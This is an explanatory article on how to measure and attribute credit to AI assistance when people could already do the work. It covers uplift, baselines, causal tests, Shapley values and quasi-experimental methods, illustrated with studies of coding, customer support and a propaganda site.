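# Attributing results to AI assistance when people could already do the work

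## What it means to credit AI with a result

Attributing a result to AI means working out how much of it depended on the AI. That is hard when people could already do the work. Programmers wrote software, chemists found drug candidates and hackers broke into networks before language models existed, so the fact that someone used AI for such work doesn't show how much it added. Economists face this problem when they estimate AI's effect on productivity, as do governments when they assess whether a new model makes it easier to build a weapon.

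Suppose a team writes reports. The team is a pipeline, meaning a chain of people, tools and procedures that turns inputs into a finished result. With its usual staff and software, it produces 80 acceptable reports a month. This is its prior capacity, meaning what the pipeline could produce before it used AI. After adopting a language model, the team produces 100. The model drafts 60% of the text, and the staff write the rest and check everything. Working alone, the model would produce 30 acceptable reports a month.

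### AI share, uplift and credit

The 60% is the AI share, the fraction of the work product that AI generated. Uplift is the difference that access to AI makes to what people achieve, measured against a stated baseline. The team could already produce 80 reports, so against that baseline the uplift is 20 reports, or 25%. Assigning credit requires a rule for dividing the 100 reports between the people and the model.

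If the reports are about equally long, the model drafts the equivalent of 60 reports a month and the staff draft 40, down from 80. So two thirds of the model's text replaces text the staff would otherwise have written. If checking the drafts had taken all the time the staff saved, the team would still be producing 80 reports a month, with the same 60% share and no uplift. Conversely, a model that contributes one formula to a long report has a tiny share, but if nobody on the team could have found the formula, the whole report depends on it.

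Google reports that AI generated 25% of its new code in October 2024, 50% by fall 2025 and more recently 75%, with human developers then reviewing the AI-generated code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. These shares alone don't measure how much more software Google produces.

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, used public code to estimate both how much code AI writes and how much it raises output in the same population. They trained a classifier to tell AI-written Python functions from human ones. Most of their human examples dated from 2018, before capable models existed. For the AI examples, one language model described each human function in English and a second model wrote a new function from the description. The team then ran the classifier on code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their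 work, and compared each developer's output at different levels of AI use. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), the version published in *Science*, estimates that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States and that this raised quarterly output by 3.6%. The 3.6% is less certain, because Daniotti and colleagues concede in the preprint that their design is not optimized for identifying causal effects, and the field experiments they cite found larger ones. Output here is also a count of code contributions, and Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, list confusing output volume with productivity among the reasons studies of AI coding seem to contradict each other.

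Credit is hard to divide even with perfect data. In a team that produces 100 reports, the people alone could produce 80 and the model alone could produce 30. Removing the model would therefore reduce output by 20, and removing the people would reduce it by 70. Crediting each with the loss its removal causes accounts for only 90 reports, while crediting each with what it could do alone accounts for 110. Any rule for credit has to deal with this overlap. One such rule is the Shapley value, which gives each contributor its average added value across all the orders in which they could join.

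*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents several conflicting uses of the word "uplift". Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, apply it to any gain in human performance from AI access, the UK AI Safety Institute applies it to help for bad actors, and OpenAI, which rarely uses the word, applies it to differences between model versions. Although the word suggests improvement, uplift can be negative, since some trials find that AI makes people worse at a task.

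### Potential outcomes and randomized trials

The uplift of 20 reports depends on how many reports the team would have produced without the model in the month when it produced 100 with it. Nobody observed that number. It is a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened in the same case without the AI. The standard way to reason about counterfactuals is the potential outcomes framework, which Holland (1986) set out in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, building on work by the statistician Donald Rubin. Every unit (a person, a task, a team in a given month) has two possible results, Y(with AI) and Y(without AI), and the effect of the AI on that unit is the difference between them. Only one of the two ever happens, so nobody can observe the effect. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. One of his examples is a fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic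 program. Nobody can observe the score that child would have had at the end of the same year under the standard program.

One way around the problem is to assume that things would have stayed the same. The figure of 80 came from earlier months, so it can serve as the counterfactual only if the team would have kept producing 80. If output was already rising, the assumption fails. In other cases it can be very safe. Someone who flicks a light switch feels sure that the room would otherwise have stayed as it was, though Holland points out that they lose that confidence if the light has been flickering on its own.

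The other way gives up on the single unit and estimates an average:

Average effect = E[Y(with AI) − Y(without AI)]

The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, E[Y(with AI)] − E[Y(without AI)], where E is the average over all units in some population. The two averages can come from different units, with some people working with the AI and others without it.

If the keenest analysts adopt the model first, they may well outperform their colleagues for reasons unrelated to the model. A randomized controlled trial avoids this problem by assigning analysts to groups at random. Researchers might flip a coin for each of 200 analysts, give the model to those who get heads, and have the rest, the control group, work without it. Skill, motivation and easy assignments then even out between the groups, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow, so the difference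 in average output estimates the model's average effect.

A trial measures the effect of AI assistance on the particular people and tasks it includes. Field experiments at large firms found that programmers with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks a week, while a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a 19% slowdown. Michels and colleagues suspect that the age of the code explains much of the gap. They think AI helps programmers who are starting something new, but helps less, or even slows them down, when they work on large, long-established software, though none of the studies they reviewed was designed to test this.

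Trials of AI also have a practical weakness, because people assigned to work without AI may use it anyway. A patient in a drug trial's control group probably can't get the drug, but someone with an internet connection can open a chatbot. This is called contamination, and if the AI helps, it makes the measured effect too small.

### Why an average does not settle a single case

Even a perfect trial that establishes the average effect of AI assistance doesn't show whether the AI caused one particular report. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, treat causation in an individual case as a separate problem from estimating an average, and illustrate it with a lawsuit. More than three thousand women sued Pfizer, claiming that its drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes, and then that it had caused theirs. The court was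 willing to consider the general claim only for the highest dose, and found the specific claim unproven in both test cases. In such a case, we know that the woman took the drug and fell ill, but observing her more closely doesn't show whether the drug caused her illness.

Suppose the report team has 120 reports due each month and completes 80 without the model and 100 with it. The model may have rescued 20 reports and spoiled none, or it may have rescued all 40 that would have failed and spoiled 20 that would have succeeded. The net gain is the same in both cases, so the chance that a given finished report needed the model is somewhere between 20% and 40%, and more data of the same kind will not narrow the range. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) makes the general point that even the best and most extensive data on average effects can only put bounds on the probability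 of causation in a single case.

AI assistance could plausibly make a report worse. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites an experiment in which consultants who used GPT-4 on a task beyond its abilities were 19% less likely to reach a correct solution.

### Choosing the baseline

An effect, as Holland puts it, is "always relative to another cause". Medicine has long worked this way. Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, notes that a trial of a drug against a placebo estimates a different effect from a trial of the same drug against an established treatment. For the report team, the same 100 reports give very different uplifts (all figures invented):

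| What the team would have had instead | Reports a month | Uplift of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No software at all | 40 | 60 |
| Ordinary office software, offline | 65 | 35 |
| Office software and web search (its prior capacity) | 80 | 20 |
| Extra staff for the same money | 90 | 10 |
| Last year's language model | 95 | 5 |

Each row is useful to someone. A manager with a fixed budget should compare AI with the extra staff. A developer deciding whether to release a new model may care most about the comparison with last year's model, if everyone already has it. Almost no office today works with no software at all, so a seller who used that comparison would exaggerate the product's benefit.

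Published studies vary in what the control group could use. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running trials of AI assistance. Some of the studies limited the control group to basic web search or non-AI tools, and others gave it human experts or alternative software. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Code completion goes back at least to 1996, when Microsoft's Visual Basic began suggesting the names of functions.

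The baseline also changes over time, because as AI spreads into everyday tools, a comparison with unaided people describes fewer real situations. But updating the baseline with every model creates what one of the experts called a "boiling frog" problem. If four successive models each add 5 reports a month, each looks like a minor improvement on the one before, even though the team has gone from 80 reports a month to 100.

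### What can change besides the number of reports

So far the only measure has been a count of acceptable reports. AI can also change their quality, cost and speed, and who is able to write them, and any of these can change without the others. The count doesn't show a change in quality unless it moves a report across the pass mark. It also doesn't include cost. Michels and colleagues describe three developers who ran about a hundred AI agents on one software project and were billed $1.3 million for thirty days.

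AI can speed up work more than it increases the work's value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. One likely reason is that people use AI for tasks they wouldn't have bothered to spend a long time doing by hand, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data. All these numbers are self-reports, and METR suspects they are too high.

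The research group Epoch AI used language models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to make each change that 41 core contributors made to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributor-days included changes estimated to take more than 24 hours in total. Epoch treats these estimates only as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers "would build less or build differently."

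Studies differ on who gains from AI assistance. According to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support agents by 14 to 15% on average and that of novices by 34%. The Complexity Science Hub reports that in its study of GitHub, experienced developers gained but early-career developers showed no significant benefit. The largest change may be for people who could not do the task before. Their baseline is zero, so a percentage uplift is meaningless, and the useful measure is how many of them now succeed.

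### Results that would have come later anyway

Suppose the team has a fixed backlog of 960 reports. It would finish in twelve months at 80 a month without the model, and in a little under ten at 100 a month with it. After six months the model's uplift is 120 reports. After twelve months it is zero, because the team would have cleared the backlog by then anyway. The model still helped, since the average report arrived more than a month sooner, but a year-end count doesn't show this.

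Epidemiologists have worked through this problem with disease. In *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, Greenland and Robins (1988) imagine soldiers exposed to radiation by a nuclear test. Within 20 years, 24 of them develop leukemia, where 18 would have done so without the exposure. The radiation may have caused 6 cases and had nothing to do with the other 18. Or it may have brought every case forward by five years, in which case it contributed to all 24, and the 6 extra cases are those that would otherwise have occurred after the 20-year cutoff. Even with a perfect comparison group, researchers can't distinguish these possibilities without some knowledge of how radiation leads to leukemia. Höfler notes that courts count something as a cause of harm whether the harm would otherwise have come later or not at all.

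A discovery that people would have made a year later without AI resembles the cases that radiation brought forward. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) tracks record results over time in several fields. Language models contributed to the records in two series on algorithmic optimization, but neither series shows a clear change in slope. The models may have found improvements that people would have found at around the same time. METR had expected an acceleration and calls the result something of a puzzle.

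### Tests for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for instance through a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The EU's AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models, and laws in New York and California require developers to report safety evaluations publicly. Several companies have also promised to base their precautions on the results.

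Many of the tests involve the model alone, answering multiple-choice questions or working through a long task as an agent. In red-teaming, people probe it for harmful behavior, usually without a control group. In the report team example, a test of the model alone measures something like the 30 reports it could write by itself. But the danger often depends on what the model adds for a person who already has textbooks and a search engine. Evaluators measure this with human uplift studies, which are mostly randomized trials. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their experts, 15 were randomized and 7 looked at least partly at worst-case misuse. Half had 110 participants or fewer. Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals instead. A trial can also cover only a few of the routes an attacker might take, so finding no uplift on one route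 doesn't rule out uplift on another.

According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, many current capability thresholds refer to increases in human ability without specifying whether the comparison group already has AI. The same model could therefore cross a threshold when compared with novices who have a search engine, but not when compared with novices who have last year's chatbot.

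## Dividing credit when people or the AI could have done the work alone

The simplest way to decide whether to credit AI with a result is to ask whether the result would have occurred without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test. AI passes this test if, for example, it supplied a formula that nobody on the team could have found.

The but-for test does not work when people could also have produced the result. Suppose the report team is checking a client's accounts. An analyst and the model each read them and flag the same serious error at the same moment. The manager, who acts on any flag, corrects it. Without the model, the analyst's flag would have been enough, so the model fails the test. The analyst fails it for the same reason. Neither gets any credit, although the manager would have missed the error if neither had flagged it. This is overdetermination, in which two causes are each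 enough to produce the result.

Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, describe two fires, each big enough to destroy a house. If the fires merge and burn the house down together, they call it duplicative causation. If one fire burns the house down before the other arrives, they call it preemptive causation. Neither fire passes the but-for test in either case, a result they say contradicts common sense and court decisions.

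The simultaneous flags are duplicative causes. In a preemptive version, the model flags the error at nine in the morning. The manager corrects it and cancels the analyst's check, which would have found the same error that afternoon. Only the model found the error, but it still fails the but-for test. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes a lender who refuses Alice a loan because she is a woman, and so never runs the credit check she would have failed. Her gender also fails the test, since her bad credit would have led to the same refusal.

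One way to save the test is to describe the result in more detail. For example, the correction "at nine in the morning" would not have happened without the model. Wright and Puppe object that this trick can turn anything into a cause. If the description of an injury mentions the victim's hat, the injury as described would not have occurred without the hat.

### Necessary elements of a sufficient set

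Wright (1985), in *Causation in Tort Law*, gives a better test, building on work by the legal scholars Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, called NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set), a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held and were together enough for the result, but would not have been enough without it.

When the flags were simultaneous, one such set contains the model's flag and the manager's habit of acting on any flag. Together they were enough to get the error corrected, but the habit alone was not. The analyst's flag isn't in this set, so it can't make the model's flag redundant. The same reasoning applies to a matching set that contains the analyst's flag instead of the model's, so both flags were causes.

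If the model flags the error at nine, the test instead counts only the model as a cause of the correction. Any set of conditions leading from the analyst to the correction would have to include the analyst finishing the check, which never happened. Wright and Puppe give the example of a victim who drinks a fatal dose of poison but is beheaded with an axe before it takes effect. The axe killed her, because the poisoning was never completed.

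The NESS test can also count a contribution as a cause when it was neither necessary nor sufficient alone. Suppose a manager acts only when at least two reviewers flag an error, and the model and two analysts all flag it. The manager would still have acted if any one flag had been missing, but not on one flag alone. The model's flag and one analyst's flag are sufficient together, and neither is sufficient without the other, so the model's flag was a cause. By the same reasoning, so was each analyst's flag. Wright and Puppe reach the same conclusion about a proposal that received three votes and needed only two.

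*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) objects that the test never defines "sufficient". An analyst who is on duty, competent and due to check the accounts seems sufficient for the correction, just as the poison seems sufficient for the death. Wright and Puppe answer that every step of the process must have taken place, and that a guarantee of the result isn't enough. Applying the test therefore requires knowing in some detail how the work was done.

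### Actual causation

The computer scientists Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, try to make such judgments precise by writing a case down as variables and equations. For the simultaneous flags, let M stand for the model flagging the error, A for the analyst flagging it and C for the manager correcting it. Each equals 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and

C = M or A

One event is a cause of another if the second depends on the first in some suitable variation of the case. Halpern and Pearl allow a variation in which the analyst doesn't flag the error. In that variation, the manager corrects the error only if the model flags it, so the model's flag is a cause of the correction. The analyst's flag is also a cause, by the same argument.

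Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, allows fewer variations, since an investigator may hold other variables only at their actual values. If A stays at 1, the manager corrects the error whatever the model does. Only removing both flags changes the result, so the two flags together are the cause and each is part of it. If the manager had needed both flags before acting, each would have been a cause in its own right. This stricter definition therefore distinguishes work that either party could have done alone from work that needed both.

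The preemptive case requires another variable, F, for whether the analyst finishes the check. The analyst finishes it only if the model hasn't already flagged the error, so in fact F was 0. Holding F at 0 and removing the model's flag leaves the error in the accounts, so the flag was a cause. The analyst's presence was not a cause, because the manager corrects the error at nine whether or not the analyst is on duty.

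Without F, the equation is the same as for the simultaneous flags, so the verdict depends on how the investigator describes the case. Halpern and Pearl consider this an advantage, since people can then argue about which description is better. They also conclude that to show one cause took effect first, an investigator needs some fact that would have been different if the other had. That fact might be the side on which the bullet entered in a shooting, or a timestamp or saved draft in AI-assisted work.

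A cause may still have made little difference. Wright and Puppe distinguish causation from liability. In their account, someone who caused an injury may escape liability if it would almost certainly have happened anyway, through causes nobody is responsible for. Similarly, the model caused the correction at nine, but the company gained only a few hours from it.

### The chance that a success needed the AI

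The tests so far assume that the investigator knows what the analyst would have done without the model. Often the only data are success rates with and without AI. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, work out what such data can establish about a single case. Applied to AI, their probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that a success achieved with AI would have been a failure without it:

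PN = P(failure without AI, given that the person used AI and succeeded)

Suppose a randomized trial finds that people complete a hard task 10% of the time without AI and 15% of the time with it. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| Out of 100 attempts | AI never causes a failure | AI causes as many failures as the data allow |
|---|---|---|
| Succeed with or without AI | 10 | 0 |
| Succeed only with AI | 5 | 15 |
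| Succeed only without AI | 0 | 10 |
| Fail with or without AI | 85 | 75 |

In both columns, 15 attempts succeed with AI and 10 succeed without it, so the trial can't distinguish between the columns. If AI never causes a failure, all 10 attempts that would have succeeded without AI also succeed with it. The other 5 successes depended on AI, so the probability of necessity is (0.15 − 0.10)/0.15, or one third. If AI instead causes all 10 of those attempts to fail, the 15 that succeed with it would all have failed without it, so every assisted success depended on AI. Anything in between also fits the data. The second column is extreme, but the consultants who did worse with GPT-4 show that AI can cause some failures.

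The formula that produced one third therefore gives only a lower bound unless AI never causes a failure. The upper bound depends on how many attempts would fail without AI and so could be rescued. Here 90 of the 100 attempts would fail, so all 15 assisted successes could be rescues. The report team had only 40 reports to rescue, so its upper bound was 40%. On hard tasks that people rarely complete either way, success rates are very weak evidence of whether a particular success needed the AI.

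This matters in court, where the standard is often whether something was more likely than not the cause. According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often required that an exposure at least double the risk of harm, because the lower bound then reaches 50%. In the example, AI multiplies the success rate by only 1.5, so a court using that rule would reject the claim that a given success needed AI, even though the true probability could be as high as 100%. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, also points out that when the risk less than doubles, the statistics alone can't show whether causation is more likely than not.

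More detailed data can narrow the range. Suppose the 10 unaided successes all came from ten easy versions of the task, which people always complete without AI. If people using AI also complete all ten, the AI isn't causing any failures, and exactly one third of their 15 successes needed the AI. If they fail all ten, their 15 successes all came on versions that nobody completes unaided, so every success needed the AI.

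Records of what people do outside a trial can help too. Tian and Pearl give an invented example in which 16 of every 1,000 patients in a trial die when given a drug, and 14 of every 1,000 die without it. From the trial alone, the share of deaths among people given the drug that were caused by it could be as low as 12.5%. Outside the trial, 1,000 people choose to take the drug and 2 of them die, while another 1,000 choose not to and 28 die. The trial implies that 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if none had taken the drug. Since 28 people died among those who avoided it, none of those who took it would have died without it, so the drug caused both of their deaths. Researchers could apply the same reasoning to AI if they had both a trial and records of similar people deciding for themselves whether to use it.

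### The Shapley value

Causal tests identify causes without dividing the credit among them. The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, does divide it. For the report team (80 reports from the people alone, 30 from the model alone and 100 together), the calculation imagines the two sides joining the work one at a time, in each possible order:

| Order of joining | Added by the people | Added by the model |
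|---|---|---|
| People first | 80 | 20 |
| Model first | 70 | 30 |
| Average | 75 | 25 |

The model gets credit for (30 + 20)/2 = 25 reports, the average of the 30 it could produce alone and the 20 it adds to the people's work. The people get credit for the other 75. Without the model, the team would lose only 20 reports. The extra 5 credited to the model are half of the overlap, which is the 10 reports by which the two separate outputs, added together, exceed the joint output. The simultaneous flags overlap completely, because whoever comes first adds the whole correction and whoever comes second adds nothing, so each gets half the credit.

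The rule has an unusually strong mathematical justification. As *Explaining the "Why"* (2026) sets out, it is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, or axioms, which are meant to capture fairness:

- The shares add up to the total (efficiency).
- Contributors who would add the same amount to any group of the others get equal shares (symmetry).
- A contributor who adds nothing to any group gets nothing (the null player condition).
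- If the total is the sum of two separate scores, each contributor's share is the sum of its shares of the two (additivity).

Crediting each side with the loss its removal causes breaks the efficiency condition, since it accounts for only 90 of the 100 reports.

The calculation requires knowing what every combination of contributors would produce. With two sides, this means finding out what each produces alone. *Intelligent Machines and Incomplete Information* (2024), which applies Shapley shares to a pair of employees, defines an employee's output alone as what they would produce in a probation period. Similarly, a team could run its model by itself for a few weeks. The calculation grows quickly with more contributors, because three can join in six orders and ten in more than three million.

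Partly for this reason, researchers use shortcuts. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), which deals with systems of several AI agents, presents its method as an approximation of the Shapley value, but credits each worker agent with the drop in the score when that agent is removed. On the report team, this shortcut would give the model 20 reports instead of 25. A credit score that a developer describes as "Shapley-based" may be either the Shapley value or this shortcut, so it is worth checking which.

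The model's share also depends on who counts as a contributor. Suppose the people are two analysts, either of whom could produce 40 reports alone or 60 with the model. If the analysts are counted separately instead of as one group, the model's share falls from 25 reports to about 23, although the month's work is the same.

A more serious objection is that a fair division doesn't show what would happen if the team stopped using the AI. Suppose a new version of the model could produce 60 reports alone, and the team still produces 100 with it. The model's Shapley share rises to (60 + 20)/2 = 40, but without the model the team would still produce only 20 fewer reports. The additional credit reflects what the model could do without the people, which doesn't matter as long as the people are there.

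### Matching the rule to the decision

A manager deciding whether to buy the model, or keep paying for it, should use the number of reports the team would lose without it, which is 20 here. If the model costs as much as 22 reports are worth, the team would lose money on it, even though its Shapley share is 25. The 30 reports the model could write alone matter only if the manager is considering running it without the staff. The Shapley value is better suited to dividing a fixed sum, such as revenue that the staff and the model's supplier have agreed to share, because the payments have to add up to the total.

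How a prize should be awarded depends on what it is for. *The Function of Prizes*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, discusses mathematicians who independently make the same discovery at the same time. If a prize exists to identify genius, both deserve it. If it exists to reward progress, neither does, because if either had not worked on the problem, the other would still have made the discovery at nearly the same time. A commenter replied that nobody can control how many people will solve a problem. Cutting the prize until two people never solve it at once also raises the chance that nobody does. Encouraging both solvers was therefore not necessarily a mistake, even if one turned out to be redundant.

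The same choice arises in disputes over AI discoveries that people were close to making. A prize for ability could use a test of actual causation to decide who found the result, while a prize for progress should depend on how much sooner the result arrived than it otherwise would have. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues that even a full record of who contributed what can't determine whether the AI's part should reduce a person's professional credit, or who is responsible if a judgment shaped by AI causes harm.

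For risks, the relevant measure depends on whether the harm has already happened. An investigator looking into one successful attack may want the probability of necessity, which is the chance that the attack would have failed without AI, even though the estimate is uncertain. Someone deciding whether to release a model can often use the expected change in the number of successful attacks instead. If attackers will make 1,000 attempts, and AI raises their success rate from 10% to 15%, the expected number of successes rises by 50. The increase is the same whether AI makes 50 failing attempts succeed and causes no others to fail, or makes 150 succeed and causes 100 others to fail.

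Tian and Pearl also define a probability of sufficiency, which they recommend for policy questions about people who have not yet been exposed to something. Here, it is the chance that someone who failed without AI would have succeeded with it. On the same data, this probability is between 5.6% and 16.7%, and it equals the lower figure if AI never causes a failure.

Overdetermination can still mislead a regulator when there are several models. Suppose two models each raise the success rate to 15%, and attackers who lose one can switch to the other. Withdrawing both models would prevent 50 successes, but withdrawing only one would prevent none. If each developer applies the but-for test to its own model, each will conclude that its model adds no risk. A regulator who can act on both models should measure the effect of removing them together.

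### Measuring credit as time gained

People would often have achieved the same result without AI, only later. Halpern and Pearl discuss an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett that shows how differences in timing complicate causal claims. Heavy rain in April keeps a forest from catching fire in May, and lightning burns it down in June. Without the rain there would have been no June fire, but Bennett finds it unacceptable to say that the rain caused the forest fire when it only delayed it. On Halpern and Pearl's account, the rain caused the fire to happen in June rather than May, but did not cause there to be a fire.

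An AI that handles paperwork, so that researchers solve a problem a year sooner, has a similar role to the rain, except that it brings the result forward. It caused the solution to arrive this year as opposed to next year. An AI that finds the solution itself, a year before the researchers would have, is more like the model that flagged the error at nine, and it did cause the solution. The two AIs get different causal verdicts, but each has saved a year. For most practical purposes, the year is the better measure of what the AI added:

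Time gained = date of the result without AI − date of the result with AI

Suppose a company would have found a cheaper manufacturing method after 18 months without AI, but finds it after 6 with AI. The method saves $10,000 a month, so the 12 months gained are worth $120,000. Crediting the AI with the full $1.2 million that the method saves over ten years would exaggerate its contribution tenfold. The time gained has no value if the company can't use the method until a new factory opens in month 24.

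When results arrive one after another, the time saved on each can be added up. In the 960-report backlog, the first report arrives hardly any sooner with the model and the last arrives 2.4 months sooner, so the average gain is 1.2 months. Across all 960 reports, the total is 1,152 report-months of earlier access.

Success rates, like the year-end count of reports, can miss such gains entirely. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* makes the same point about an exposure that shortens lives without changing how many people die before a study ends.

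Whether the time gained lasts depends on what comes next. *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* describes speeding up progress as giving people things earlier than they would otherwise have had them, and says the speed-up may be temporary or permanent. If each discovery builds directly on the one before, making the first a year earlier may bring all the later ones forward by a year. But if the next step must wait for a clinical trial that starts on a fixed date, the people without AI may catch up before the trial begins.

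If people might never have found the result, the expected time gained can be infinite, so the calculation needs a cutoff. Suppose an AI makes a discovery today that people would otherwise have had a 50% chance of making in two years and a 50% chance of never making. If we count only the next ten years, the expected time gained is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 years. With a twenty-year cutoff, it is 11 years.

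## Estimating what people would have produced without the AI

Most teams that adopt AI don't run a trial, but many have records of what they produced beforehand. An evaluator can use those records to estimate what a team would have produced without AI, and compare that with what it did produce.

### Projecting past output forward

The evaluator first defines the output. For the report team, it is a report that passes the manager's check, and the same check must apply before and after adoption. The evaluator then collects records from before adoption. A single month could be unusually good or bad, so the records should go back far enough to show any trend and the usual seasonal swings.

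The evaluator then adjusts for changes in staff, money and demand. If the team hired two people in the month it adopted the model, the reports they would have written without it belong in the baseline. So does any extra output from other things a bigger budget paid for, such as a subscription to a financial database. Demand is easier to overlook. If clients ordered only 80 reports a month before adoption, the team might have been able to produce 90, in which case its records understate its prior capacity. But the evaluator shouldn't adjust for changes that the model caused. If faster delivery attracts new clients, removing the extra demand from the figures also removes part of the model's effect.

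Suppose that, after these adjustments, output had been growing by one report a month and was 80 in the last month before adoption. Projecting this growth forward gives 86 reports six months later. The team produces 100, so the estimated effect is 14 reports, not the full increase of 20. Statisticians call this method an interrupted time series.

This projection assumes that the earlier trend would have continued. One way to check is to pretend that the team adopted the model six months earlier than it did. Output was then 74 reports a month, so the projection for the last month before adoption is 80, which is what the team produced. If the projection had missed by ten, an effect of 14 would not mean much. The estimate also depends on the growth rate. If true growth had been two reports a month instead of one, the projection would be 92 instead of 86, and the effect only 8.

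A simple before-and-after count can show a very large increase. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) counts commits (saved changes to code) in four projects that adopted the coding agent OpenHands. The total rose almost fivefold, from 151 before adoption to 752 after. The paper presents this as a naive description rather than an effect size. The projects had little activity beforehand, and people may well adopt an agent because they are about to do a lot of work.

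Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) had better records for *Generative propaganda*. They studied DC Weekly, a site that looked like an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation, which used it to spread invented stories, largely about Ukrainian corruption. To pass as real, the site also regularly published articles taken from elsewhere. Until September 20, 2023, the operators copied these almost word for word, mainly from The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT. After that, they had OpenAI's GPT-3 rewrite articles. Wack and colleagues could date the switch because the copied wording stopped and some articles accidentally included parts of the model's instructions.

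They analyzed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023 and found the site published 2.4 times as many a day after the switch. The site had cut back sharply on publishing in the two months before the switch, so they used the busier months before the cutback as the baseline. Including the quiet months would have made the increase look larger.

The range of topics also grew. Wack and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the mix of topics in each article, and measured its entropy, which is higher when an article is spread more evenly over more topics. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which shows that individual articles mixed more topics, but not necessarily that the site covered more of them. The operators also began using a wider range of sources, including Fox News, and published more international news and more about guns and crime. Hamas attacked Israel less than three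 weeks after the switch, which probably explains some of the extra international news. The increases for guns and crime remained after Wack and colleagues controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine.

In a survey experiment with 880 American adults, articles about the war in Ukraine from before and after the switch made readers more likely to agree with the main claim by similar amounts. Readers also found the site equally credible.

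Even the increase in volume may not be entirely due to the model. Wack and colleagues can't rule out other changes inside the operation at the same time. Copying an article also takes little effort, so the operators could perhaps have published far more before the switch than they did. But they also had AI score possible source articles by importance, which may have sped up choosing what to publish.

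### Difference-in-differences

A team's own records can't show what else would have changed after adoption. For that, the evaluator needs people who didn't adopt. Suppose a similar team in the same company works without the model, and its output rises from 70 to 80 reports over the same six months. The difference-in-differences method subtracts its gain from the report team's:

Effect = (100 − 80) − (80 − 70) = 10 reports

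The projection gave 14. The existing trend accounts for 6 of the 20 extra reports, and the second team's gain suggests that another 4 came from something that affected both teams, such as easier assignments.

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that the two teams would have gained the same amount if neither had adopted the model. Nobody can observe this, but an evaluator can check whether the teams gained similar amounts before the adoption. If the second team rose from 64 to 70 while the report team rose from 74 to 80, they pass this check. They could still have diverged later for reasons unrelated to the model.

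"The same amount" can also mean the same number of reports or the same percentage. If the second team were smaller and had gone from 40 to 50 reports, it would still have gained 10, but it would have grown by 25%. At that rate, the report team would have reached 100 without any help, so the model would have added nothing. The evaluator has to decide whether similar teams tend to gain similar numbers of reports or grow at similar rates, and earlier records may help.

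*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the source of the gain of about 15% mentioned earlier, applied difference-in-differences to 5,172 customer-support agents for a large business-software company. The AI assistant suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. It ran on GPT-3, and most of the rollout took place in late 2020 and early 2021, so the results are evidence about an early model. Agents got access at different times, partly because only two trainers were available and the budget was limited. This made it possible to compare agents who already had the assistant with those still waiting for it.

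The raw figures exaggerate the effect. Agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 chats an hour and agents who never got it resolved 1.7, but the first group was resolving 2.0 before getting it. Agents also get faster with experience, and those without the assistant went from about 1.8 chats an hour to 2.5 over their first eight to ten months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated a gain of 0.47 chats an hour, or 23.9%, when they adjusted only for month and location. The estimate fell to 0.30, or 15.2%, when they also adjusted for differences between individual agents and for months of experience.

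On average, customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved barely changed. The least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more chats an hour, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant gain and their quality declined slightly.

Managers chose who got access first, and could have picked agents who were about to improve anyway. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore predicted each agent's access from the date the first person on their team got it, which depends less on that agent's own prospects. This gave a larger estimated gain of 0.55 chats an hour. Before they got the assistant, agents who received it in their fifth month had been improving at the same rate as those who never got it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at Alibaba, also found that generative AI helped customer-service agents speed up their chats.

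Finding a comparison group is harder when people decide for themselves whether to adopt an AI tool. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) studied 806 open-source projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. They dated each adoption by the first appearance of a Cursor settings file in the project's public code. They estimated each project's chance of adopting Cursor from its age, its activity and how that activity had changed over the previous six months. They then matched the adopters with 1,380 projects that had a similar chance of adopting but never did.

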